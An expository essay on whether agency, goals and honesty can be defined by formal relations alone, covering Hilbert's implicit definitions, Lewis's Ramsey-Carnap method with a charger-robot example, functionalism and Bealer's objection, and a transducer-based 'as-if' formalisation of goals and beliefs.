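# Whether agent, goal and honesty can be defined by formal relations alone

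## What it means to define a term by its relations

A relational definition identifies the things a term covers by how they relate to other things, and leaves open what they are like otherwise. For example, a grandmother is the mother of a parent, whatever her height or blood type. "Gold" is not defined by relations to other things. A lump of metal is gold because its atoms have 79 protons, and it would still be gold if nothing else existed.

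Philosophers of mind, and later computer scientists and mathematicians, have tried to define "agent", "goal" and "honesty" by relations, as "grandmother" is defined. For instance, one might say that a system has a goal when it keeps bringing about the same result from many different starting points. That definition could fit a bacterium, a person, a company or a computer program, and one could apply it without first settling what a mind is. Critics suspect that it leaves out the important part, because they think a system could stand in all the right relations without having anything inside it that deserves to be called a goal. Whether they are right depends partly on what "relation" and "inside" mean, and people on both sides use these words in more than one sense.

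### Relations and structure

Bertrand Russell explained in *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (1919) that, for mathematical purposes, the only thing that matters about a relation is the cases in which it holds. "Father" is then a set of ordered pairs, each with a father first and his child second. One can draw such a relation as a map, with a dot for each thing and an arrow for each pair. The map shows the relation's structure, and two relations have the same structure when the same map can represent both.

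Suppose that in a small firm Ann supervises Bob and Carol, and Bob supervises Dan. The relation is the set {(Ann, Bob), (Ann, Carol), (Bob, Dan)}, and its map has four dots and three arrows. The same map fits four lakes if Lake 1 drains into Lakes 2 and 3, and Lake 2 drains into Lake 4. If we match Ann with Lake 1, Bob with Lake 2, Carol with Lake 3 and Dan with Lake 4, then one person supervises another exactly when the first person's lake drains into the second's. This matching is an isomorphism, which is a one-to-one matching f such that x R y holds exactly when f(x) S f(y) holds, where R and S are the two relations. Someone who knew only the structure could not tell whether the things related were people or lakes. If Carol also starts to supervise Dan, the structure changes even though the people are the same.

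Russell thought that in mathematics, and to a very great extent in physical science, the logical pattern of the relations between things matters and their intrinsic nature does not. He made an exception for "pure philosophy", and most of the dispute over agents and goals falls under that exception.

### Hilbert's points and lines

The classic example of a definition by structure comes from geometry. In *The Foundations of Geometry*, Hilbert (1902) asked the reader to consider "three distinct systems of things", which he called points, straight lines and planes. He defined them only through the axioms, without first explaining what a point is. He treated "between" in the same way. If B lies between A and C, it also lies between C and A; of any three points on a line, exactly one lies between the other two; and a few more axioms of this sort complete the definition. Any objects and relations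 that satisfy the axioms fit the definitions.

Logicians call a definition of terms by their relations an implicit definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* gives a small example with two axioms: there are at least two points, and every point lies on at least two lines. If we treat "point", "line" and "lies on" as blanks, the axioms set a condition that some ways of filling them meet and others don't. Two students enrolled in the same two courses meet it, with the students as points, the courses as lines, and "is enrolled in" as "lies on".

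Hilbert wanted to be free to interpret his basic terms in any way that satisfied the axioms. To show that his axioms were consistent, he interpreted "point" as a pair of real numbers and gave "line" and "lies on" matching numerical interpretations. Any contradiction in the geometry would then also be a contradiction in the theory of real numbers. He told the logician Gottlob Frege in a letter of December 1899 that love, law and chimney-sweep could serve as his basic elements, provided the axioms held among them.

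Frege accepted that the axioms define something, but he argued that they define an abstract relation that many different things can satisfy, including the points and lines of ordinary geometry. He also denied that a consistent description guarantees that anything fits it. His example was "A is an intelligent being, A is omnipresent, A is omnipotent", which may be free of contradiction and still describe nobody. On one reading, which scholars dispute, Frege had a deeper objection, that removing the meaning of words can hide a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". In ordinary English these contradict each other, because a nightmare is a dream. Without their ordinary meanings they are compatible, since both are true if "Jones" refers to the number 7, "had a nightmare" means "is prime" and "had a dream"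 means "is greater than 12".

The same applies to "agent". Philosophers use a general method, the Ramsey sentence, to replace a theory's new terms with blanks, as Hilbert did. Anyone who applies it to "goal" and "belief" has to accept whatever fills the blanks, even things we wouldn't ordinarily call goals or beliefs. The usual way to guard against this is to let some of the theory's other words keep their ordinary meaning.

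### Two senses of "formal", two senses of "inner nature"

The given terms of a definition are the words in it that keep their ordinary meaning, such as "causes" or "sensor reading". Calling a definition "formal" can mean that it is written in mathematics, or that it has no given terms apart from logical ones like "every" and "at least two". A definition can have either property without the other. For example, Hilbert's axioms use "point" and "between" as blanks, but he wrote them in ordinary German with some mathematical vocabulary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* point out.

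The opposite combination, exact mathematics with undefined terms, is far more common in work on agents. For example, one can describe an agent as a function from sequences of sensor readings to actions. The function is exact, but it doesn't specify which physical events are sensor readings and which are actions, so somebody still has to decide that. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) criticize many definitions from artificial intelligence and robotics for relying on intuitive notions of sensing, acting and having goals. They argue that a definition of agency should not presuppose action. Undefined terms are acceptable, since few definitions outside pure mathematics can do without them, but a definition is only as clear as the terms it takes for granted.

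"Inner nature" is ambiguous too. It can mean inner organisation, which is how the parts of a system affect one another, or intrinsic nature, which is what the parts are in themselves, including their material. Inner organisation is a set of relations, and two systems with quite different parts can share it. So a person who insists that agency depends on what is inside may still be offering a relational definition. For example, Barandiaran and colleagues write that their conditions require "that we look inside", but they are looking for a certain organisation, whose components may be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. A definition by relations alone cannot accommodate the view that only living tissue can have goals, however other materials are organised.

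### Four thermostats

A definition based only on relations can use several kinds of relation. It can use input-output behaviour, meaning the outputs a system would give to every possible sequence of inputs, including sequences that never occur. It can use the causes and effects among the system's internal parts. It can use the system's history, such as what its makers built it to do or what it did last week. Or it can use the system's relations to observers and other systems. For example, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving and acting.

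A thermostat shows how much hangs on the choice. Once a minute it receives one of three readings: cold (below 19 °C), mild (19 to 21) or hot (above 21). It turns the heater on when the reading is cold and off when the reading is hot. On a mild reading it leaves the heater as it was. Here are four ways to build one, under the simplifying assumption that the room's temperature changes only on the minute:

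- A strip of two metals bends as it warms or cools and opens or closes a contact, with a small magnet that holds the contact in place through the mild range.
- A program on a silicon chip compares the latest reading with two stored thresholds and keeps a record of whether the heater is on.
- The same program runs on a rack of electromagnetic relays.
- A lookup table, stored on the same kind of chip, holds a ready-made output for every possible sequence of readings. It compares nothing with any threshold. The device finds the entry for the readings so far and sends out what is written there.

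Nobody could build a lookup table that covered a thermostat's useful working life. If the thermostat takes one reading a minute, with three possible values, there are 3⁶⁰ sequences for an hour, or roughly 4 × 10²⁸. But a table for any fixed number of minutes is possible in principle, and philosophers use such tables to object to definitions based only on behaviour.

Until the table runs out, the four devices have the same input-output behaviour. The table below shows whether each kind of definition can tell two of them apart.

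| What the definition uses | Strip and chip program | Chip program and relay program | Chip program and lookup table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input-output behaviour | No | No | No |
| Inner causes, with the whole device in one of two states | No | No | No |
| Inner causes, part by part | Yes | No | Yes |
| History | Only if they came about differently | Only if they came about differently | Only if they came about differently |
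| Observers or other systems | Only if these treat them differently | Only if these treat them differently | Only if these treat them differently |
| Material of the parts (not a relation) | Yes | Yes | No |

The two rows on inner causes draw on the account of computation in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012). On this account, a physical thing carries out a computation when its physical states can be grouped and matched with the computation's states so that, whenever the computation moves from one state to another, the physical thing is reliably caused to make the matching move. Suppose the computation has only two states, "heating" and "idle". The closed contact of the metal strip counts as heating, and so does the stored record in either program. The lookup table also meets the condition, because grouping together all the sequences of readings after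 which the heater is on gives the right transitions. So at this level of detail, examining the inner causes adds nothing to examining behaviour.

Partly for this sort of reason, Chalmers preferred a finer description, in which a system's state is a list of substates, one for each part, and each part has its own rule for what it does next. The programs have separate parts for the reading, the thresholds and the record of the heater. The strip has no such division, and the lookup table has a different one. But a description can be finer still, down to single relays and transistors, and at that level the two programs differ too. So "the same inner organisation" always means the same at some level of detail. Chalmers conceded that a single object carries out many computations at once and that which ones matter to us depends on our interests. He denied that this makes the matter subjective, because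 whether an object carries out a given computation is a fact about its causes and effects.

The bottom row is almost the opposite of the part-by-part row. The two programs are organised in the same way but differ in material. The lookup table has the same material as the chip program but is organised differently.

### What a definition of "agent" should capture

Judging any of these definitions requires a rough idea of what it is meant to define. Barandiaran and colleagues summarized the definitions of agency they had collected as "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in some environment, and drew three conditions from this summary.

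To be an agent, a system must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and some paper, by contrast, make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them together. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also being an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

It must also be the source of what it does, which they call interactional asymmetry. This turned out to be hard to pin down. Spending energy is a poor test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do the work and is still acting. Statistical measures of influence do little better: a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look almost alike, except for a split second. The authors settled for something weaker, that the system sometimes changes the terms of its exchange with the environment, and wrote it as

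dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S)

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other, and p is the part of Q that the agent can alter during a period T. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, but the equation for p breaks the symmetry. The equations are also a good example of mathematics with given terms, because they would hold for any two coupled things if one sometimes alters the coupling. They are about agents only because S is described as the "state of the agent".

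Finally, the system must have goals or norms and adjust its behaviour to them, so that it can succeed or fail. Planets don't meet this condition, because they cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from that person but isn't adjusted to any norm of theirs, so it is not an action. A kitten warmed by its mother has its own need met, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food under the control of its own metabolism meets every condition, so it counts as an agent under this definition.

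They explain where such norms come from in their full definition. They define an agent as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. They claim that none of this presupposes agency, which seems right, though they still take "depends", "enables" and "maintains" as given and let them mean different things in different cases.

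None of the four thermostats is an agent by this standard, because switching the heater does not keep the device in existence and somebody else picked 19 and 21 degrees. All four are agents by the standard in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, since one can view each as sensing the temperature and acting on the room.

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) set out to express the informal idea of an agent mathematically. He worked with systems of variables whose next values depend, with fixed probabilities, on their present ones. He proposed that an entity is any pattern across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles meet this criterion, as he noted, so not every entity is an agent. He then defined action and perception for such entities but left goals undefined.

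### Policy, environment and utility function

Most mathematical work on goals starts further along, with inputs and outputs already marked. A policy is the rule that gives a system's next output from its past inputs and outputs. The rule may be random, in which case it gives a probability for each output:

π(aₜ | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

where o stands for an input, a for an output and the subscripts count time steps. The thermostat's policy gives "on" with probability 1 after a cold reading, and after a mild reading if the last output was "on"; otherwise it gives "off". All four devices have this policy, because a policy is just input-output behaviour written as a rule.

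The environment is whatever receives the outputs and supplies the inputs. Like the policy, it can be written as a rule, one that gives the probability of the next input based on all the inputs and outputs so far. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of every possible sequence of inputs and outputs.

Researchers use a utility function to represent a goal. It gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of a policy in a given environment is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability. A reward function gives a number to each step instead, and the sum of these rewards serves as the utility. For the thermostat, a natural utility function counts the minutes the room spends between 19 and 21 degrees.

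How well the thermostat does by that measure depends on both the thermostat and what it is connected to. If it is wired to a cooling unit instead of a heater, its policy is unchanged, but a cold reading now makes the room colder, so the device keeps cooling the room as long as it has power.

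## Terms defined by their place in a theory

Hilbert left every geometrical word in his axioms blank. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), the American philosopher David Lewis left blank only the words that a theory introduces and kept the ordinary meaning of the others. Two years later he applied this method to words for mental states, and that work is still the best argument philosophers have for defining such words by relations.

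Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduced the idea with a detective story. A detective tells a group of people that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room seventeen minutes later, and so on. Nobody has heard the names X, Y and Z before and the detective doesn't explain them, but by the end everyone knows what they mean. X is whoever did the things that X does in the story. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all of it, and no other three people did, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. These identifications follow from the story and the facts, so nobody has to decide to make them.

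Lewis thought that scientific terms like "hormone" get their meaning from their roles in a theory, and that "pain" and "belief" do too. A role is a place in a pattern of causes and effects, and a realiser is whatever fills it.

### The method step by step

Suppose a theory introduces some new terms, t, and also uses terms that we already understand, o. We can write the whole theory as one long sentence:

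T(t, o)

The terms o are the given terms. They can come from mathematics or everyday speech, and they can include "because" and "it is a law that". Lewis did not require them to name observable things.

The next step is to replace each new term with a variable and to put "there are" in front. This gives the Ramsey sentence, an idea of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey:

∃x T(x, o)

In words, there are things that stand in the relations the theory describes. Ramsey noticed that this sentence has exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the original theory. A scientist who wanted only those consequences could use it instead of the theory. But the sentence cannot define the new terms, because it no longer contains them.

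Rudolf Carnap added a second sentence to do that job, now known as the Carnap sentence:

∃x T(x, o) → T(t, o)

The Carnap sentence is the conditional that if anything realises the theory, the things named by t do. Together with the Ramsey sentence, it is equivalent to the theory. The Ramsey sentence contains the factual claims, and the Carnap sentence has no consequences in the old vocabulary apart from logical truths, as one would want of a definition.

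Lewis accepted the Carnap sentence only for a theory with exactly one set of realisers. If a theory has no realisers, the Carnap sentence leaves open what the theory's terms name. Lewis held that they name nothing, as when people say there is no such thing as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If a theory has several sets of realisers, the Carnap sentence implies that the terms name one of them, without settling which. Lewis preferred to say that the terms name nothing in this case too. Similarly, "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons, and "the moon of Venus" names nothing because Venus has none. Both phrases still mean something, since we know what they would name if each planet had exactly one moon.

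So his definition is

t = the one and only x such that T(x, o)

where x stands for as many things as there are new terms. The first term names the first of these things, the second term names the second, and so on.

Lewis made an exception for theories that are slightly wrong. If Y really went to the attic at 11:37, then nobody did exactly what Y does in the story, but we would still say the detective had found Y. So the terms should name whatever comes nearest to realising the theory, if one candidate is nearest and near enough. He said near-realisation is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand."

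The demand for a unique realiser is more contentious. Lewis saw no reason why scientists shouldn't hope to meet it, and he suggested asking whether people would call a theory false if they learned that it had two sets of realisers. If they would, Lewis was right about what they mean, and if they would call it true, Carnap was right. If they couldn't decide, the two accounts would be competing proposals for tidying up our language.

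### A robot that returns to its charger

Here is a small theory of belief and goal for a robot with a camera, wheels and a battery:

1. When the camera picks up the charger's light at a place, this causes the robot to believe that the charger is at that place.
2. When the battery falls below 20 per cent, this causes the robot to have the goal of charging.
3. The goal of charging and the belief that the charger is at a place together cause the wheels to drive the robot there.

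The new terms are "believes that the charger is at" and "has the goal of charging". All the other terms, including "causes", are already understood. In this theory, belief is a single relation between the robot and places, with no separate state for each place. Lewis likewise treated human belief as one state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers.

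To get the Ramsey sentence, we put X for the belief and Y for the goal:

There are states X and Y such that, for every place p, (1) light at p causes the robot to be in X towards p, (2) a low battery causes the robot to be in Y, and (3) being in both X towards p and Y causes the robot to drive to p.

The Carnap sentence adds that if there are such an X and Y, then belief and the goal of charging are such a pair. Lewis's definitions are:

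- Belief is the X such that, for some Y, the pair X and Y satisfies (1) to (3) and no other pair does.
- The goal of charging is the Y such that, for some X, the pair X and Y satisfies (1) to (3) and no other pair does.

An engineer opens the robot and finds a memory register that stores the coordinates of the last place the light appeared, and a one-bit flag that switches on when the battery runs low. While the flag is on, a steering program reads the register and drives the wheels. If nothing else in the robot fits the theory, then the robot's belief that the charger is in the hall is the state in which the register holds the hall's coordinates, and its goal of charging is the state in which the flag is on.

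However, the wire that carries the low-battery signal to the flag also fits. A low battery causes a voltage on the wire, and the voltage helps to cause the driving by way of the flag. The register and the wire therefore satisfy the three sentences as well as the register and the flag do, so by Lewis's rule the robot has neither a belief nor a goal.

We can repair this by strengthening the theory. We add to (1) that the belief lasts until the light appears somewhere else, and to (2) that the goal lasts until the battery is full. If the voltage on the wire is only a short pulse, it no longer qualifies. But as Lewis pointed out, a stronger theory is less likely to have several realisers but more likely to have none. If the flag actually switches on at 18 per cent, nothing in the robot fits the theory exactly, and the flag is only a near-realiser.

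### Why the definitions are not circular

Sentence (3) mentions both the belief and the goal. If we defined a belief as whatever combines with a goal to cause driving, and a goal as whatever combines with a belief to cause driving, the definitions would be circular. Lewis's definitions avoid this because their right-hand sides contain only variables and given terms, not the words "belief" or "goal".

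Simultaneous equations work in much the same way. For example, x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 both contain x and y. Neither equation determines x on its own, but together they give x = 7 and y = 3. Equations can also have no solution or many, just as a theory can have no realisers or many.

The method needs some words that we already understand. Lewis gave the example of defining the sensation of red as the state that red things tend to cause in us, and "red" as the property that tends to cause that sensation. He thought both definitions could be correct, but nobody could work out what either word means from these two definitions alone. In the robot's theory, words like "battery" and "wheels" connect the definitions to things we already know about. Without any such words, the theory would face the mathematician Max Newman's objection that we could learn almost nothing from it except how many things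 there are.

The given terms must also keep their meaning throughout. The philosopher John Winnie published a proof that scientific theories cannot have unique realisers. Lewis accepted the proof but denied that it affected his account, because Winnie allowed words like "is bigger than" to change their meaning when applied to the theory's new entities.

### Functionalism

Lewis applied the method to the mind by treating common sense as a theory. He proposed collecting common beliefs about how mental states, stimuli and movements cause one another, and using them to define all the mental words together. Brain science could then show which states fill the causal roles. If pain is by definition the state that fills a certain role, and a certain neural state fills it, then pain is that neural state.

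Functionalism is the view that what makes something a pain or a belief is the role it plays. George Bealer's *The Self-Consciousness Argument* describes it as an attempt to keep the best parts of two older theories. Behaviourists thought that being in pain was a disposition to respond to stimuli in certain ways, but they could not explain how mental states interact, or how two creatures with the same input-output behaviour could differ in what they think. Identity theorists thought that being in pain was a particular physical state, such as the firing of "C-fibres", the usual placeholder for whatever state brain science eventually finds. This gave pain real causes and effects, but it implied that a creature without C-fibres could not be in pain. Functionalists keep the inner causes and let different states fill the role in different creatures.

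This last possibility is called multiple realisability. A robot built from relays might store the charger's position in a set of switches and use a latch for a flag, and it would still have a belief and a goal. Lewis allowed that different states might fill a mental role in different species, or even in different people. This doesn't conflict with his demand for a unique realiser, because that demand applies within one robot, species or person at a time. He hoped that a good theory in fact has one set of realisers, but never claimed that no other set was possible.

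Functionalists disagree about what the word "goal" names when the realisers differ. For Lewis, it names the realiser, so one robot's goal is a flag and the other's is a latch. On the other view, having the goal means having some state that fills the role, which both robots do. In *Self-Consciousness and Reductive Functionalism*, Båve calls the first view realiser-functionalism and the second role-functionalism.

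On both views, the definition depends on inner organisation. Suppose a technician watches the camera picture and the battery gauge and drives the robot by remote control, exactly as the robot would have driven itself. The robot responds to light and low battery as before, but none of its states fills either role, so it has no belief about the charger and no goal of charging. The material of the parts matters only if one of the given terms refers to it. For example, Lewis discussed a theory that defines hormones by their roles but also requires them to be chemical substances.

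A lookup table is a harder case. We can group its entries, as with the thermostat. The entries for histories where the light last appeared in the hall can play the role of the belief that the charger is there, and those for histories where the battery has run low and has not yet been recharged can play the role of the goal. If such groups count as states, the table satisfies the theory.

Requiring the belief and the goal to be states of separate parts would exclude the table. So would allowing only reasonably natural states, a condition Båve includes to keep functional definitions from becoming trivial. How much inner organisation the method requires of a system therefore depends on how detailed the theory is and on what counts as a state. Neither restriction would satisfy critics like Ned Block, who describes systems that have the right organisation but seem to have no mind.

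### Which commonplaces, and who chooses them

The method turns a theory into definitions, but someone has to supply the theory. Lewis wanted it to contain only commonplaces that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone else knows, and so on. He thought the meanings of words are common knowledge in this sense. He admitted that it is a myth that anyone introduced "pain" or "belief" as terms of a new theory, but his working hypothesis was that the words mean what they would mean if the myth were true. He had not tested this hypothesis, but he offered as evidence that many philosophers have felt that such commonplaces are true by definition.

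To allow for mistakes, he suggested that a system needs to satisfy only most of the commonplaces. This works badly for the charger robot, because its theory has only three sentences, so "most" means two. In the original version, any effect of the light paired with any effect of the low battery satisfies the first two sentences. The proposal suits common sense better, because common sense has hundreds of commonplaces.

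Other functionalists start from other theories, and *Self-Consciousness* (Bealer, 1997) lists many of them. Hilary Putnam at first wanted something equivalent to the table of rules for a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer. Sydney Shoemaker preferred an idealised version of common sense, and the early Jerry Fodor an idealised scientific psychology. The theory can also include facts about a creature's surroundings, its linguistic community or its ancestors' evolution.

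These choices decide what counts as an agent. If the theory treats as essential the commonplace that agents feel disappointed when they fail, the charger robot is not an agent. If we keep only what is true of people, bacteria, companies and robots alike, the robot very likely qualifies, but then we have chosen the theory with robots in mind. Barandiaran and colleagues would add that an agent's norms must come from its self-maintenance. Lewis's method could turn any of these theories into a definition, but it gives us a reason to choose one only if we want to know what people already mean by "agent". Even then, people may not agree on enough commonplaces to settle the disputed cases.

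Holism is also a problem. Each definition contains the whole theory, so a change to one sentence changes the definition of every term. If engineers raise the battery threshold in sentence (2) from 20 to 25 per cent, they also change the definition of "belief", although that term does not appear in the sentence.

Lewis considered two responses. The first was to define the terms by the latest version of the theory, but then their meanings would keep changing without anyone noticing, and two scientists who disagreed about the value of a constant would mean different things by the same words. The second was to define them by the original version and rely on near-realisers when that version turned out to be slightly wrong, but then a historian of physics might know more about the meaning of "electron" than a working physicist does. Lewis thought each option was "defensible at some cost" and hoped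 for something in between, but didn't know what it would look like.

Holism has an even stranger consequence for mental terms, which Lewis held "stand or fall together." Suppose the theory includes the principle that nobody ever believes she is in pain without being in pain, and that this principle is so important that nothing violating it counts as a near-realiser. If someone's usual "I am in pain" state then occurred without her usual pain state, her states would no longer realise the theory, and she would have no mental states at all. Lewis acknowledged this consequence but did not commit himself to the principle.

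### Awareness of one's own states

Bealer's 1997 objection concerns states that are about other mental states. Any full theory of the human mind, he argued, must contain something like this principle: if a person is in pain and introspects, she will be aware that she is in pain. "In pain" occurs twice here, the second time inside a description of what she is aware of. Lewis's method replaces both occurrences with the same variable:

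If a person has R₁ and R₃, then she stands in relation R₄ to the proposition that she has R₁.

R₁ is whatever fills the role of pain, R₃ the role of introspection, and R₄ the role of awareness. Suppose that in humans R₁ is the firing of C-fibres, and that Maria is in pain and introspecting. Then she has R₁ and R₃, so she stands in R₄ to the proposition that her C-fibres are firing. By definition, standing in R₄ to a proposition is being aware of it, so Maria is aware, just by introspecting, that her C-fibres are firing. This seems plainly false, because people noticed their pains long before anyone had heard of nerve fibres.

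We could leave the second "in pain" as it is, but then the definition of pain would contain the word "pain" and really be circular. We could instead drop such principles from the theory. Bealer reports that his critic Michael Tooley accepted the proof as valid but questioned whether the principles belonged in the theory. Functionalists can hardly drop them, since Lewis and Shoemaker both held that introspective access is part of what defines an experience.

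Lewis has a possible answer to this problem, because he identifies human pain with the firing of C-fibres. Båve notes that someone with this view can say that Maria's belief is about that physical state, whether or not she thinks of it as physical. Bealer objects with a case in which a creature with a different physical make-up from Maria's notices that it is thinking. Both can conclude that someone is thinking, and they agree about this. But if each one's thought is about its own realiser, there is no single conclusion for them to agree on.

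McCullagh (2000), in *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness*, treated the second occurrence differently. He suggested that Maria is aware that she has some physical property that plays the role of pain. This leads to a regress if the whole theory is used to specify the role, because we would have to state the theory inside one of its own sentences, then again inside that copy, and so on. McCullagh avoided this by using a simpler theory for the inner copy, one that leaves out thoughts about mental states. The simpler theory would describe the mind of an unreflective creature, perhaps a gerbil, but it would be enough to pick out the role of pain.

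Suppose we add a fourth sentence to the charger robot's theory: if the robot has the goal of charging and runs a self-check, it comes to believe that it has that goal. Under Lewis's method, the robot would come to believe that its flag is on. Under McCullagh's, we use the first three sentences to spell out the new belief, so the robot believes that it is in some state that a low battery causes and that helps drive it to where it believes the charger is. A relay robot could believe the same thing about itself.

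McCullagh admitted that this assumes ordinary people have the idea of a causal role, which many may never have considered. He replied that, if functionalism is true, a belief about causal roles is at least true of exactly the creatures in pain, unlike a belief about C-fibres. Bealer answered in *Fregean equivocation and ramsification on sparse theories* that definitions based on theories with these principles removed face new counterexamples.

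Båve concedes that Bealer's argument refutes the standard form of functionalism, but he thinks the argument depends on Bealer's assumption that the content of the word "pain" is the property of being in pain. On a rival view, conceptual role semantics, the content is a concept, and how people use a concept in thinking makes it the concept it is. For example, a concept is the concept "and" because, roughly, people who believe two things separately are disposed to believe them joined by it, and vice versa.

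The principle about introspection can then mention Maria's concept of pain, which gets its own variable and role, without implying that she is aware of her C-fibres. But to keep the problem from returning, Båve has to exclude from the theory the statement that the concept of pain refers to pain, although he thinks it is obviously true. He argues that a theory used for definitions needn't contain every truth. That seems reasonable, but his reply still depends on the substantial assumption that we can pick out each concept by its role without mentioning what it refers to.

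Bealer's solution is to keep this kind of definition but let the variables stand for mental properties instead of their physical realisers. The definitions then correctly describe Maria as aware of a mental property. But they no longer imply that anything whose physical states fit the pattern has a mind, so Bealer thinks functionalists lose their solution to the mind-body problem.

As McCullagh observed, the objection doesn't apply to creatures without thoughts about their own mental states, so it doesn't affect the definitions of belief and goal for the original charger robot. It may apply to a definition of honesty, because being honest might require a speaker to have beliefs about what it believes, and Bealer says the method gets that kind of state wrong.

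## The view that behaving as if one had goals and beliefs is enough

Under Lewis's method, the charger robot has a goal when it drives itself but not when a technician drives it by remote control. A definition based on input-output behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because in both the robot behaves as if it wanted to charge.

Researchers who work with such definitions rarely claim that having a goal is nothing more than behaving as if one had it. They try to define exactly what it is to behave as if one had goals and beliefs, and they leave open whether a "true" agent needs something else. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) call this the as-if approach in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They note that some authors count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others insist that such devices only resemble agents in some ways. McGregor and colleagues don't take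 sides, because they think it is worth explaining in what sense a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent even if the sceptics are right. They were inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent.

Saying that something acts like a rational agent requires a theory of what a rational agent would do. McGregor and colleagues chose a very simple theory, in which a rational agent maximises the probability that a certain event happens at least once.

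### Systems as transducers

Their first step is to replace a system with its behaviour, which they represent by a mathematical object called a transducer. A transducer has two parts:

π = (p, t)

Here p gives the probability of each possible output, and t gives the transducer that π becomes after each possible output o and each input i that might follow. That transducer has its own output probabilities and successors, and so on without end.

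This definition relies on coinduction, a rigorous mathematical method for defining endless objects. It looks circular because it defines transducers in terms of transducers. Ordinary definitions of this kind build up from a simplest case, but this one has none.

The thermostat shows that the idea is harmless. It consists of two transducers, which we can call On and Off:

- On turns the heater on. After a cold or mild reading it stays On, and after a hot reading it becomes Off.
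- Off turns the heater off. After a mild or hot reading it stays Off, and after a cold reading it becomes On.

Each entry mentions the other, but together they determine what the heater does after any sequence of readings, however long.

The metal strip, the chip program and the relay program are all the same transducer, and so is a lookup table that never runs out. The theory therefore ignores inner organisation as well as intrinsic nature. McGregor and colleagues show how to turn any machine with internal states into a transducer, and many different machines give the same one. They also show that a transducer contains the same information as a list giving the probability of each output sequence given each input sequence, where no output may depend on later inputs. A transducer is therefore a policy written in a form that is easy to follow one step at a time.

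The theory takes the inputs, the outputs and the length of a step as given. It also assumes that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, over any number of trials. No observer could learn this from a finite amount of observation.

### Teleo-environments

McGregor and colleagues then describe a goal and a set of beliefs with a single object, which they call a teleo-environment. Like the system, it is a transducer, but it takes the system's outputs as input and gives the system sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal that means either "success" or "nothing". The system never receives this signal, so it cannot in general determine whether it has succeeded.

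The probability that a policy π succeeds in a teleo-environment ε is

S(π, ε) = P(first success at step 1) + P(first success at step 2) + P(first success at step 3) + …

Only the first success counts. A policy is optimal for ε if no other policy has a higher value of S.

If a system's policy is optimal for ε, McGregor and colleagues consider it permissible to say that the system believes its surroundings work as ε does and has the goal of bringing about success. Nothing in the theory requires ε to resemble the system's real surroundings, and the success signal need not exist physically. Beliefs and goals have to be attributed together because neither can be inferred from behaviour without the other. A man who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade.

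Suppose a small robot turns left or right once a minute, always towards whichever of two lamps flashed last. We may say that it wants to find a battery and believes that each turn towards the last flash has an even chance of leading to one. If that belief were true, the robot would eventually find a battery with probability 1, so no policy could do better.

Many other policies would do equally well, though. A robot that turned left or right at random would also find a battery eventually, and the theory does not penalize delay. Both robots are therefore optimal for the same teleo-environment, although only one responds to the lamps.

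### Updating as if success had not yet come

A rational agent changes its beliefs as it learns, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to do so. Ideally, the beliefs attributed to an as-if agent could change in the same way.

Suppose that a system's policy π is optimal for a teleo-environment ε, and that the system gives an output, receives a reading and then follows policy π′ from that point on. McGregor and colleagues prove that π′ is optimal for the teleo-environment we get by updating ε on the output, the reading and the assumption that success did not occur at that step. The system has no evidence for this assumption, which may well be false. They call the procedure value-laden filtering because the update depends on the goal as well as the evidence.

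The following story has the same structure and numbers as their example. Nina wants to tell her brother that his flight is cancelled. She leaves a note at his flat, and there is a 90 per cent chance that he finds it. If he does, he goes to his office. Otherwise he goes to the airport. Nina doesn't know where he went, and she can send one more message, either to the office or to the airport.

He is nine times as likely to be at the office, so Nina should write there if she only wants her next message to reach him. If she wants him to learn of the cancellation, she should write to the airport. At the office he would already know, so her choice matters only if he missed the note. If she writes to the airport, he learns of the cancellation with probability 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. If she writes to the office, the probability is only 0.9. She should therefore act as if the note had failed, although it probably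 worked.

One can also keep ordinary Bayesian updating by attributing to Nina a slightly different goal, in which success can happen only once. She then believes that her brother is probably at the office, where nothing she does can count as a success, so she still writes to the airport. McGregor and colleagues prove that this change can always be made and that it leaves every policy's probability of success the same. Behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer either description of her mind.

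### Every system has some interpretation

Every system is optimal for some teleo-environment. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, define a "doom environment" in which success is impossible, whatever the system does. Every policy has a success probability of zero there, so every policy is optimal. We can therefore describe a thermostat, a weathervane or a random-number generator as a perfectly rational agent that believes its situation is hopeless.

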